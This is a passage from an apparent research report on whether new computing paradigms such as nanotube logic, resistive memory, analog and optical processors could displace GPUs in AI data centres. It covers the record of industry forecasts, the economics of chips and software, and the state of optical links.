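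The processor showed that nanotube CMOS works, but it was far from competitive. Its transistor channels were about 1.5 micrometres long, similar to the process Intel used for its 386 processor in 1985, and the team ran the chip at about 10 kilohertz. In 2020 the same group moved the process into two commercial factories, at Analog Devices and the American contract manufacturer SkyWater, and cut the time needed to coat a wafer with nanotubes from 48 hours to 150 seconds. SkyWater and its university partners have since stacked nanotube transistors and resistive memory above ordinary silicon, using an old generation of manufacturing technology.

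Chinese researchers have concentrated on better materials. In 2020 a group at Peking University reported arrays of aligned tubes with a density of 100 to 200 per micrometre and a purity above 99.9999%, and made transistors from them that outperformed silicon ones with similar gate lengths. IBM's 8-nanometre spacing works out to 125 tubes per micrometre, so the density was in the right range. In 2024 Peking University researchers built a small AI accelerator from 3,000 nanotube transistors. It multiplied 2-bit numbers on a three-by-three grid of arithmetic units, and running a language model would take a vastly larger chip.

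TSMC is also still working on nanotubes. In 2025 its researchers presented a p-type transistor that carried 0.9 milliamps per micrometre of width when on and 20 picoamps when off, a ratio of 45 million. That ratio would be ample for logic, but CMOS also needs a matching n-type transistor. The company treats the work as long-term research, and its main development programme still uses silicon.

### Why they stalled

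The fate of these four technologies depended less on their own performance than on whether the technology they were meant to replace was still improving. Flash gained layers faster than 3D XPoint did, and changes in the shape of silicon transistors let them keep improving without carbon nanotubes. Resistive and magnetic memory found a market in embedded chips, where flash had become too hard to shrink, although neither had matched bulk flash or DRAM on cost.

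Low sales volume was decisive only for Optane, which companies produced at factory scale but could not sell to enough buyers. Embedded memory avoided this problem because chip-makers added it to wafers that customers were already buying. Nanotube and spin logic have not reached the stage where volume would matter.

Optane and HPE's The Machine suffered because they required programmers to work differently. Optane's modules needed adapted applications for their most distinctive use, and HPE relied on open-source developers to write programs for The Machine. Microcontrollers with resistive or magnetic memory can run much the same code as before. Nanotube processors could also run existing software because they use ordinary digital logic, and the MIT chip ran standard 32-bit instructions on its 16-bit hardware.

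Materials problems are the main reason carbon nanotubes and spin logic stalled. They were also serious for HP's memristor, but much less so for Optane, whose cells worked in products for years.

Some people in the industry think that companies abandoned these technologies for business reasons rather than technical ones. Optane is their best example. Data Center Dynamics quotes Intel as saying that it was reviewing businesses that were "not sufficiently profitable" or outside its core strategy, and CBINEWS blames bad timing. Williams's cost estimates support this view. He told Brown that development costs at least ten times as much as research, and commercialisation ten times as much as development. A company can therefore fund research for a decade, as HP did from 1997, and still stop when costs are about to rise a hundredfold.

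But a business reason can have a technical cause. Optane lost money largely because its layers were expensive to make, and waiting longer would not have helped Intel without a cheaper process. One rough test of whether the technology itself was at fault is whether anyone else takes it over. Other manufacturers took up resistive memory after HP's plan failed, which suggests that HP's choice of market and partner was part of the problem. Nobody has resumed production of 3D XPoint, even in a memory shortage. Nanotube research has continued in China and at TSMC without IBM's deadline, and engineers there are still working on the same three problems.

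## How accurate have forecasts of new hardware been?

HP's dates for the memristor were promises about its own product, so they are weak evidence of what informed outsiders can predict. Expert panels have also predicted when new devices would be ready, and some of those dates have passed.

### Three picks from 2011

The committee behind the ITRS, the chip industry's roadmap until 2015, wanted to speed up work on one or two promising devices. Its device and materials specialists reviewed nine memory and seven logic candidates and, according to the ITRS, reached a near-consensus. For memory they chose STT-MRAM and redox resistive memory, the main type of RRAM. For logic they chose carbon-based electronics, which covers nanotubes and graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The 2009 edition of the ITRS had already singled out carbon.

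The specialists were looking for devices that factories could make within 5 to 10 years, or between 2016 and 2021. That wording doesn't specify what counts as success, so the table uses two tests.

| Pick | Made in volume by 2021? | Displaced the incumbent? |
|---|---|---|
| STT-MRAM | Yes. Samsung began shipping it as embedded memory in 2019 | No. Processors still use SRAM as their fast on-chip memory |
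| Redox resistive memory | Yes. Panasonic began mass-producing microcontrollers with it in 2013 | No. Flash still dominates storage |
| Carbon-based electronics | No | No. Logic chips still use silicon |

On a lenient reading, the two memories partly pass the second test, because they now do a job in small embedded chips that flash can no longer do easily.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

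The panel gave no percentages and wrote only that the three technologies would "likely" be ready. The UN's climate panel uses that word for a probability of at least 66%, so 70% is a reasonable assumption. On volume production, two forecasts were right and one was wrong, which gives a Brier score (the mean squared error, where lower is better) of (0.09 + 0.09 + 0.49) / 3 = 0.22. That is slightly better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. On displacing the incumbent, all three were wrong, which gives 0.49, about twice as bad. If the panel had been 90% sure of each pick, it would have scored 0.28 even on volume production, worse than always saying 50%.

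Three predictions are too few to measure forecasting skill, and they leave out the 13 candidates that the panel passed over. If the panel had given each of those a 10% chance of volume production and all of them had failed, its average score over all 16 would be 0.05. A forecaster who knew nothing about the devices and gave each a 10% chance would have scored worse, at 0.11. On those assumptions, the panel did know something about which devices would reach volume production.

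Its technical notes have also held up well. They recommended STT-MRAM particularly for embedded memory, because a factory needs only three or four extra masks to add it, and named cost per bit as the main challenge. They also identified the purity and placement problems that still limit nanotubes.

In the same working group's survey, nanowire transistors, the candidate closest to today's gate-all-around designs, scored slightly higher than carbon nanotubes. The panel may have preferred carbon because the committee had asked for a device that could enable "a paradigm shift", and a nanowire transistor is a modest change to an ordinary one.

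The roadmap's negative forecasts were its most accurate. Its early surveys of logic devices found nothing with high potential to displace CMOS in general-purpose computing in the 2020s, and nothing has displaced it so far.

### The deadline for replacing SRAM and flash

The 2011 edition also called on the industry to have new memories in manufacture by 2018 to replace SRAM and possibly flash, arguing that both would soon reach the limits of shrinking in two dimensions.

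The specialists were largely right about the limits. Flash manufacturers ran out of room on the flat surface of the chip and moved to 3D flash. SRAM cells have nearly stopped shrinking, and TSMC's barely changed in size between its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre generations. Processor designers have responded by giving SRAM more area or adding it on a separate chip. Neither limit led to a replacement, because engineers found cheaper ways to keep using the old memory.

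### Dates for steps within CMOS

The roadmap also gave dates for changes to the silicon transistor itself. Semiconductor Digest's *2007 International Technology Roadmap* (2008) reports the dates from the 2007 edition, which looked ahead to 2022.

| Step | Roadmap date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| High-k metal gates | 2008 | Intel started production in late 2007 |
| Flat transistors on a very thin silicon layer | 2010 | Production in the mid-2010s, mostly for low-power chips |
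| Multiple-gate transistors, such as FinFETs | 2011 | Intel started production in 2011 |
| End of shrinking for ordinary flat transistors | After 2012 | TSMC started one more flat generation in 2014 |
| Channels made of compound semiconductors, germanium, nanowires or nanotubes | After 2015 | Silicon nanosheets in 2022, and still no compound or nanotube channels in mainstream logic |

The FinFET date is impressive. The high-k date was easier, since Intel already had working high-k processors in early 2007.

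The roadmap was less accurate about performance. Its target was for transistors to become 17% faster every year, and it projected that multiple-gate designs would sustain this rate until 2019, which would have made transistors about 6.6 times faster than in 2007. The clock speeds of the fastest desktop processors rose only from about 3 to 5 gigahertz over that period, although heat also limits clock speed.

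The 2017 paper that Merritt reported on predicted that transistors would stop shrinking around 2024, with the gate pitch levelling off at 24 nanometres. Today's most advanced chips have a gate pitch of about 48 nanometres. Transistors are still shrinking partly because they have shrunk much more slowly than the paper predicted.

On this record, the roadmap was better at forecasting extensions of CMOS than at picking its successors. However, its accurate dates were at most four years away, while the successors it picked in 2011 had a horizon of 5 to 10 years. The roadmap also did badly on long-range forecasts of CMOS improvements. It missed on new channel materials, which were at least eight years away, and on EUV lithography, which arrived 14 years after its first roadmap date. The length of the forecast probably matters as much as its subject.

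### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress*, measured how quickly cost forecasts get worse as they reach further ahead. They collected yearly costs for 66 products, from transistors and solar modules to polystyrene and milk, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. For each year, they calculated a trend from the previous five annual changes, extended it, and compared it with the actual costs that followed. This gave them 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead.

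Their model treats cost as a random walk. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a steady trend plus a random shock, and later years don't undo the shock. If forecasters estimate the trend from m annual changes and look τ years ahead, the squared error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

The τ term accounts for shocks, which accumulate over time, and the τ²/m term accounts for error in the estimated trend, which adds to the forecast error every year. With m = 5, the formula gives 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 30 for a ten-year forecast, so the typical error, which is the square root, is five times larger at ten years. The actual squared errors were about twice what the formula predicts, because good years and bad years each tend to come in runs. Correcting for this makes the formula fit the data well.

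Fast-improving technologies were the hardest to predict. American milk became about 2% cheaper a year, with random shocks of about 2%, while transistors became about 39% cheaper a year, with shocks of roughly 25%. Using 37 annual changes, the corrected formula gives a middle estimate of a 150-fold fall in transistor costs over ten years, with about a two-in-three chance that the real fall is between roughly 50-fold and 470-fold.

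Farmer and Lafond also show how to estimate the chance that one technology will undercut another. Suppose a rival costs a third as much as a solar module and its price stays flat, while modules keep getting cheaper at their historical rate of about 10% a year. The formula gives solar about a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years, 50% after 11 years and 78% after 20. GPUs are harder to undercut than this rival because the cost of their arithmetic is also falling. In the median forecast, a newcomer that starts out more expensive than GPUs and improves only as fast as they do would never catch up.

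Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had earlier tested six forecasting formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, was the most accurate, and a generalised Moore's law, which depends only on time, came close. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* (2017) shows that the two formulas usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts, so neither is a good check on the other.

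All these methods need past prices, and a device that nobody sells has none. They are therefore more useful for predicting the silicon that a new device will have to beat than for predicting the new device itself.

### Experts against statistical models

For a device with no sales record, asking experts is often the only option. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tested how well this works by comparing structured surveys of experts with four statistical models. It generated forecasts from various past years and checked them against actual costs in 2019. The six technologies were nuclear power, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind and two kinds of electrolyser, which make hydrogen from water, according to *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's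 research information service.

The models' middle estimates were closer to the real cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from an Italian climate research centre. The models' ranges were also much more likely to contain the real cost. Each range ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a well-judged one should contain the real cost nine times out of ten. In a separate set of forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which suggests that the experts were overconfident.

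The comparison is small, covering energy technologies whose costs tend to move together, a single end year and at most ten years of forecasting. Meng and colleagues don't conclude that models beat experts in general.

Forecasts may be more accurate if experts describe a technology instead of predicting its costs or sales. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes work by Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised. They then matched the answers to the rates at which costs had fallen for similar technologies. For solar modules, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The histories of these technologies were already known, so the test was easier than a real forecast. Still, a forecaster could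 ask similar questions about an analog chip, because its designers know far more about its parts than about its sales in 2035.

### Sources of bias

Some forecasters have an interest in the result. Farmer and Lafond list vested interest among the reasons why expert opinion can mislead, along with herding and reliance on the same information. Their example is US nuclear power, where cost forecasts were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. This problem was built into the ITRS picks, because highlighting a device also meant recommending it for faster development and making a case for funding it.

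Forecast deadlines have also slipped. ITRS's *Emerging Research Devices Summary* (2013) repeated the three picks from 2011 with the same window of 5 to 10 years, which moved the end date from 2021 to 2023. If the devices had been on schedule, the window should have shrunk to 3 to 8 years. Similarly, ITRS's 2007 edition warned that SRAM and flash would reach their limits "within the next several years", and the 2009, 2011 and 2013 editions used the same words.

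The record leaves out failures. Farmer and Lafond removed 13 of their 66 products, including nuclear power, because the costs had not clearly fallen. This was reasonable for a study of how technologies improve, but somebody judging a new device can't know whether its cost will fall. The error rates for the 53 remaining products therefore understate the error to expect for a device that is still in the laboratory.

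### Missing a fast rise

Forecasters can also be too pessimistic. In the study by Meng and colleagues, both the experts and the models overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper between 1956 and 2013, yet *Clean technology cost projections*, a 2025 dataset paper, notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts risk "getting laughed out of the room" if they predict that costs will fall 80% in ten years.

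The chip roadmap also missed the fast rise of GPUs. Its 2009 edition suggested that new devices might be used in specialised processors for recognising images or speech. That market arrived within a few years and became enormous, but GPUs made of ordinary CMOS came to dominate it.

Energy forecasters were too pessimistic mainly about products that were already on sale and whose production was growing quickly. The dates predicted for carbon electronics and HP's memristor, neither of which was an established product, were too early. If that pattern holds for AI hardware, a predicted date for an analog processor in frontier data centres is more likely to be too early than too late. A forecast for optical links, which data centres already buy in volume, could easily be too cautious.

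## How large an advantage would a new paradigm need over GPUs?

When analog or optical processors could enter frontier data centres depends partly on how much better than GPUs they must be before anyone switches. The usual estimate is ten times better.

### The tenfold rule

The investor Peter Thiel wrote in *Zero to One* (2014) that a company's technology should be at least ten times better than its closest substitute in some important respect. Thiel's threshold was for gaining something close to a monopoly, which is harder than finding customers. John Gourville's *Eager Sellers and Stony Buyers* (2006) argued that buyers overvalue what they already own by a factor of about three and developers overvalue their inventions by about as much, so the two sides start roughly nine times apart. But Gourville was writing about consumers, and a lab that spends billions of dollars on chips can test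 them first.

For chips, the main source is IEEE's 2023 chapter on beyond-CMOS devices, which sets a tenfold threshold but gives no calculation for it. The threshold is relative to a CMOS accelerator for the same job, not a GPU. If that accelerator is already twice as good as a GPU, the new device has to be 20 times as good as the GPU.

Some projected devices would pass this test easily. The same chapter includes a projection for a grid of resistive memory cells that would use 12 femtojoules per multiply-and-add step, compared with 2,700 for an optimised digital design. This 225-fold gain depends on high-resistance cells with good analog behaviour, which engineers still have to develop. The advantage would be much smaller by the time such a chip went on sale.

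### GPUs improve in the meantime

Suppose a prototype is A times as good as today's GPU and needs L years to reach the market, while GPUs double in performance every D years. If the prototype's design doesn't change, the advantage left at launch is

A × 2^(−L/D)

With a tenfold lead, a five-year wait and a doubling every 2.5 years, GPUs improve fourfold and the lead shrinks to 2.5.

By most measures, GPUs improve faster than that. The table assumes a five-year wait. It uses trends from Del Sozzo and colleagues for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, and from Epoch AI for the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold since 2023.

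| Measure | Doubling time (years) | What remains of a tenfold lead | Lead needed today to be twice as good at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic per chip | 1.43 | 0.9 | 23 |
| 16-bit arithmetic per watt (best GPUs) | 1.57 | 1.1 | 18 |
| Peak performance per dollar | 1.7 | 1.3 | 15 |
| Memory bandwidth per chip | 3.4 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 9.2 | 6.9 | 2.9 |

A tenfold lead in arithmetic therefore almost disappears after five years, while a tenfold lead in moving data efficiently would mostly remain. This favours paradigms that store the weights where the computation happens over those that only multiply faster.

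Epoch AI estimates that the doubling time for performance per dollar is between 1.4 and 2.3 years, which would shrink the original tenfold lead to between 0.8-fold and 2.2-fold. Performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Over a longer period, the pace is about the same. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance.

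A longer development time requires a much larger initial lead. If a new device takes the 15 years of Gargini's rule to reach the market, it would have to start with about 900 times a GPU's performance per dollar to have twice that of new GPUs at launch. The lead also keeps shrinking after launch. If a chip launches with 2.5 times the performance per dollar of GPUs, new GPUs match it a little over two years later, so its maker needs a second generation almost immediately.

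The formula assumes that the new device doesn't improve, which is often unfair. If its performance doubles every three years, a tenfold lead shrinks to about fourfold instead of 1.3-fold. GPU progress could also slow. Nvidia added hardware support for 16-bit numbers in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. Together these raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold, and Nvidia can't repeat them. Nvidia has also used shorter number formats to raise its headline figures, but Del Sozzo and colleagues think it implausible that such gains can continue. Their 16-bit trend excludes those gains.

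### The rest of the data centre

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued in 1967 that speeding up one part of a job helps only in proportion to that part's share of the whole. If a part accounts for a share f of the total and becomes A times better, the whole improves by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/A)

If processors draw 40% of a data centre's power and become 100 times as efficient, the site's total power falls by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.004), or 1.66. Even processors that used no power would reduce it by a factor of only 1.67.

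The 40% comes from Epoch AI, which derived it mainly from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For each watt of the GPU's rated power, the server draws 1.53 watts once its CPUs, links and storage are included. Network switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and cooling, lighting and conversion losses multiply it by another 1.4. The site therefore draws 2.44 watts per watt of GPU power, so the GPU accounts for 41% of the site's power at peak operation. The share varies between sites, partly because some chillers are twice as efficient as others.

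The simple calculation understates the saving because cooling and conversion losses fall when the chips use less power. If these losses shrink in proportion, the relevant figure is the GPUs' share of the computing equipment's power, which is 57%, and a 100-fold gain cuts the site's power by a factor of 2.3. But the calculation also overstates the saving, because a GPU's rated power includes its memory stacks and internal wiring, which a new device for matrix multiplication might not replace. If the device replaced only the parts that use half of that power, the saving would be a factor of 1.4.

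Electricity is also a small part of what AI computing costs. In *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030*, Satoshi Matsuoka (2026), who directs a national supercomputing centre in Japan, models the cost of inference per petabyte of data that a chip loads from memory, because memory speed limits how fast a model writes replies. He estimates that a GB300 bought in 2026 costs about $0.174 per petabyte, or about $2.76 an hour. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour makes up about 15 cents of that hourly cost. An otherwise identical chip that used no electricity would therefore cut the cost of inference by only about 5%.

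In Matsuoka's model the GPU accounts for about 57% of the hourly cost, so even a free chip would cut the total by a factor of only 2.3. A much faster chip could save more than a cheaper one by spreading the cost of the server and the staff over more replies, but only if the memory could keep up.

NNCTA, an American research network that assesses critical technologies, also estimates that gains in speed are worth more than gains in energy efficiency. It values a 100-fold improvement over CMOS at more than $1 trillion to the US economy for speed, about $400 billion for energy efficiency and about $100 billion for density. Improving all three 100-fold would be worth around $10 trillion, because each makes the others more useful. These figures cover every use of chips, not just AI, but they suggest that a paradigm with a large gain on one measure is worth much less than one with gains on several.

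### Fixed costs and software

A new chip also has to repay the cost of designing it and getting customers to switch. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) models how buyers choose between general-purpose and specialised processors. General-purpose processors sell in such large numbers that each buyer pays little of the design cost. A specialised processor does more work per dollar on its own task, but fewer buyers share its fixed costs. Buyers compare the work each option will do over time, and those who choose general-purpose chips can keep replacing them with better ones. Fast progress in general-purpose chips therefore makes specialised ones less attractive.

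Thompson and Spanuth found that when general-purpose processors (CPUs) were improving by 48% a year, at the height of Moore's law, a specialised chip with a 100-fold advantage had to sell about 83,000 units to pay off, and one with a twofold advantage had to sell about a million. At 8% a year, the rate around 2010, these thresholds fell to about 15,000 and 81,000. This slower CPU progress opened the market to GPUs. The GPU is now the general-purpose option in AI, and Epoch AI puts the growth in performance per dollar at 49% a year. Newcomers therefore face conditions as hard as those at the height of Moore's law, although the AI market is large enough for a successful chip to sell a million units.

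A simplified version of the model shows how software enters. Suppose a GPU costs $60,000, a new chip costs $45,000 to make, and its design and software cost $600 million. If the new chip does A times the work of the GPU, its maker breaks even after selling

600,000,000 / (60,000 × A − 45,000)

chips. If it does the same work as the GPU (A = 1), that is 40,000 chips. If it does twice the work, it is 8,000. If it does only three-quarters of the work, the maker never breaks even, however many it sells.

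That last case is realistic. Matsuoka expects the first generation of a custom chip to use 45% to 55% of its memory bandwidth, compared with 60% for Nvidia's latest chips, because the custom chip's software is less mature. At 45%, the custom chip would do three-quarters of the work that comparing its specifications with Nvidia's would suggest.

Several kinds of software contribute to this gap. A compiler has to translate a model into the chip's instructions and decide where each piece of data goes. Most researchers write models in PyTorch, a free programming framework with more than 2,000 operations. Chip-makers can build these from about 250 basic ones, but the few that take up most of the running time need kernels, short programs that specialists tune by hand. Engineers also need tools that show why a model runs slowly or gives different answers on the new chip. Nvidia has been building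 all this since it introduced its programming platform, CUDA, in 2006, and most engineers at AI labs learned on CUDA.

Iteration speed matters as well. *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues, 2025) estimates that redesigning code takes seconds to minutes on a GPU, minutes on chips such as the TPU, minutes to hours on a mesh of very small cores like the one Cerebras makes, and months on a chip with a fixed design. Less flexible chips need more planning because the compiler must lay out the whole model before it runs, though the result is often more efficient.

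The largest buyers can afford to develop software for a new chip. A team of 300 engineers at $500,000 a year for three years would cost $450 million. Serving a tenth of OpenAI's inference at the end of 2025 would have taken about $1 billion worth of GB300 chips at Epoch AI's prices. To recover the software cost from that order alone, a rival chip would have had to do about 1.9 times as much work per dollar as the GB300. At four times the volume, which OpenAI could reach in another year at its recent growth rate, the rival would need to do only about 1.13 times as much. This is harder for a start-up, which must pay for the software before it has sold any chips.

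AI agents may now be cutting this cost. Jarred Sumner, creator of the JavaScript runtime Bun, described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) how he translated about 535,000 lines of code into another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Anthropic's model Claude. If agents cut the $450 million by 90%, the first order would need an advantage of only about 1.05.

However, moving a program between languages is easier than moving a model to a new chip. Agents can check each translated function against the original, and a translation that gives the same answers is mostly finished. A kernel also has to be fast, and finding out why it is slow may take hardware knowledge that only the chip's maker has. On analog chips, answers also vary slightly from run to run, so an agent can't test for an exact match. Agents can also write better kernels for Nvidia. Overall, agents probably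 reduce the advantage a newcomer needs substantially for digital chips with good public documentation, and much less for analog ones.

The three effects compound. Suppose a new processor uses a hundredth of the energy of today's GPUs for the same work. After five years of improvement in GPU performance per watt, its advantage shrinks to a factor of about 11. When the site's other equipment is included, and cooling power is assumed to fall with the load, the new processor cuts the site's power by a factor of 2.1. If immature software loses a quarter of the performance, the gain falls to a factor of about 1.6. A gain of that size has been enough for some digital rivals to GPUs.

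### How digital rivals have fared

Google's engineers reported in 2017 that their first TPU ran neural networks about 15 to 30 times as fast as the CPUs and GPUs of its day. That passed the tenfold test, but Nvidia added Tensor Cores the same year and much of the gap closed. In Epoch AI's data, the TPU v6e offers 2.5 times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Part of that lead is Nvidia's profit margin, because Epoch AI prices Google's chips at roughly what Google pays to have them made. Google still trains its frontier models on TPUs. It has enough work to fill them and writes its own software, so it doesn't have to persuade outside customers to use them.

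Amazon has a similar advantage with Trainium, which it rents out through its cloud service. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) quotes Amazon's statement that Trainium2 has about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs and is largely sold out. Anthropic, a major customer, writes some of the chip's low-level software itself. A 30% gain was enough to attract customers because they could rent the chips without buying new hardware, and because demand for AI chips of any kind exceeded supply.

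A small lead in speed does little on its own to win market share. In 2025 AMD's best data-centre GPU was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 16-bit arithmetic, up from a fifth as fast in 2017, yet Nvidia sells more than 90% of data-centre GPUs. Del Sozzo and colleagues attribute much of this to CUDA, Nvidia's software platform, which is more efficient and more widely supported than AMD's equivalent. AMD's chip also draws 1.27 times as much power, so it does less arithmetic per watt.

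Cerebras builds a single chip about 57 times the size of an H100 GPU and keeps the model in 44 gigabytes of memory on the chip itself. By the company's figures, the chip can read this memory at 21 petabytes per second, about 6,000 times the rate of an H100. When Cerebras opened its inference service in 2024, it advertised replies only about 20 times as fast as those from GPU-based cloud services. The speedup is so much smaller partly because the chip is so much larger than an H100, and partly because the system has to do other work besides reading memory. Still, some customers value the speed enough to pay for it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would add 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity in stages through 2028.

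After Nvidia's deal with Groq, Andrew Feldman, the chief executive of Cerebras, which also makes fast inference chips, wrote that inference customers were starting to treat speed as "the entire value proposition" and that only a different architecture could provide it. Fortune (2026) also quoted Sid Sheth, who runs the chip start-up d-Matrix, welcoming the deal as recognition. Both men's companies sell chips, so they have a commercial interest in these views.

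Graphcore, a British start-up, also relied on fast memory inside the chip. Its processors had about 900 megabytes each, which suited the small models of the late 2010s but became a limitation as language models grew. Investors put roughly $700 million into the company, but its 2022 revenue was $2.7 million, and SoftBank bought it in 2024. Cerebras made a similar technical bet but survived long enough to find customers who would pay for fast replies.

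Huawei's Ascend chips found buyers without beating the best GPUs. American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying those GPUs, so Huawei only had to beat the chips Nvidia could still sell in China. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the controls, and Epoch AI estimates that it offered about a third of the H100's peak performance per dollar. Buyers still spent about $18 billion on it between early 2024 and the autumn of 2025, partly because its memory was slightly faster than the H100's.

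The controls also hurt Huawei. Reuther and colleagues note that the Ascend 910B and 910C use the same core design as the original 910, but that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them because TSMC no longer can. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the controls left a 23.6-fold performance gap between the best GPUs and those that restricted countries could buy, and that recent changes to the controls could cut it to 3.5-fold. The controls might likewise give a Chinese optical or analog processor an early market, but that market could shrink if the rules change.

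### Companies that dropped out

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's AI chip survey lists commercial chips from about 50 companies. It classes chips from only three of them, AIStorm, Aspinity and Mythic, as analog, and all three make low-power chips for devices outside the data centre.

Reuther and colleagues removed five companies from the 2025 edition. Untether AI was closing after AMD hired its staff, Esperanto was winding down, and AlphaICs appeared to be out of business. Cornami moved into hardware for computing on encrypted data, and AImotive sells designs instead of finished chips. Intel also cancelled its line of large data-centre GPUs after delivering them for the Aurora supercomputer, which suggests that money and chip-making experience are not enough on their own.

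The survey mainly records whether a chip is still available, so its count of three closures among about 50 companies may understate how many have struggled. Its table still includes Graphcore's chips, for example. Matt Murphy of the venture firm Menlo Ventures told Fortune that the sector remains difficult for venture investors.

Matsuoka estimates that a company building its own AI chip and a new data centre to run it has a 25% chance of success, a 34% chance of a mediocre result and a 41% chance of a loss. Success means earning more than the cost of capital while delivering computing at least 15% more cheaply than new merchant GPUs. These figures are his own judgments, weighted across five scenarios for the AI industry, and he would accept a range of 15% to 30% for success. Guaranteed internal demand, a secure memory supply and good timing would together roughly double the chance of success.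 The estimate is for conventional digital chips, so a company that also had to develop a new device would probably face worse odds.

### The memory shortage and limits on power

The price of ordinary memory chips rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and Matsuoka reports that memory now makes up 40% to 50% of the cost of an accelerator's parts. He estimates that a company that designs its own chip would save 20% to 35% of the purchase price by avoiding Nvidia's profit margin. But it still has to buy high-bandwidth memory from the same three suppliers, usually at a higher price and with a longer wait than a large customer. He expects a custom chip to cost about as much per petabyte as a GPU.

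The shortage reduces the advantage a new design needs over GPUs, but mainly if the design can do without this memory. If memory is 45% of the cost of a chip's parts, the parts cost 1.8 times as much as they would without it. A design without this memory must still store the weights elsewhere. GLM-5.2, a large open model, takes up about 750 gigabytes at 8 bits per number, which would fill about 17 Cerebras wafers before counting any record of the conversations. Analog grids that store weights in flash or resistive cells could benefit more, because these cells are much denser than ordinary on-chip memory. An optical processor that loads its weights from outside would gain nothing.

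The shortage makes it harder for other newcomers to compete. New chips compete with old GPUs as well as the latest ones, and Matsuoka puts the running cost of an H100 that its owner has already paid off at about $0.054 per petabyte, less than a third of the full cost of a new GB300. High memory prices delay the replacement of these old GPUs, which keeps the price of inference down. China's chip-makers are partly insulated from world memory prices. LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen, uses Huawei-designed processors with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, whose price doesn't follow the world market.

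A paradigm five years from the market may arrive after the memory shortage ends. New factories will add substantial supply in 2027 and 2028, though the leaders of SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers, have warned that the shortage could last until 2030.

Limits on power help efficient newcomers more directly. If a data centre has spare electricity, its owner can add new chips and keep the old ones running. If all its power is in use, a new chip has to replace an old one, and the owner will choose whichever earns more per watt. Suppose inference sells for $0.15 per petabyte moved, and an old H100 costs $0.054 per petabyte to run, so it earns $0.096 on each. A new chip that moves twice as many petabytes per watt of site power earns more in total as long as its full cost is below about $0.102 per petabyte, almost twice the H100's running cost.

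These limits could outlast the memory shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the best GPUs' computing power per watt has grown about 1.55-fold a year. If both trends continue, each quarter's new chips will need about 60% more electricity than those sold a year earlier. A processor that halved the power a site needs for the same work would let its owner sell about twice as much inference from the same grid connection.

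## How close are optical and analog processors?

In AI hardware, light can carry data between chips or do the multiplication. Companies call both "photonics", but optical links are already a business worth billions of dollars a year, while optical processors are still prototypes and small-volume products. Analog in-memory chips, which multiply with electric currents, share most of the optical processors' problems.

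### Optical links

Most optical links in data centres use pluggable modules, which slot into the front of a network switch and convert its electrical signals into light. Hsu (2026), in *SiPh shifts optical module bottleneck upstream*, expects sales of these modules to grow from $12.6 billion in 2025 to $45.4 billion by 2030. Laser makers are doubling their capacity for the two main types of laser in 2026, to about 50.7 million a month, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*.

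Nvidia estimates that the copper between the switch chip and the module loses about 22 decibels, so about 0.6% of the signal's power arrives. Co-packaged optics puts the converter, called an optical engine, in the same package as the switch chip. This cuts the loss to about 4 decibels, so about 40% of the power arrives. Nvidia reports a 3.5-fold gain in power efficiency, and a fivefold gain for its newer Ethernet switches, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Spectrum-X Ethernet Photonics Enters Full Production*.

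Co-packaged switches reached customers in 2026. The cloud company Lambda put one of Nvidia's switches into production in June, according to Lockwood's *Spectrum-X Photonics*. The switch has 144 ports of 800 gigabits per second, all lit by 18 replaceable laser modules. Nvidia says the Ethernet version is in "full production" and lists Meta, Microsoft and Oracle among its first adopters. The market researcher TrendForce describes a smaller rollout in *NVIDIA and Broadcom Begin Volume Ramp of CPO Switches* (2026), with Nvidia's Ethernet switches going to select partners and Broadcom's rival product shipping in limited numbers. Co-packaged parts probably make up less than 1% of the optical modules that AI data centres buy this year.

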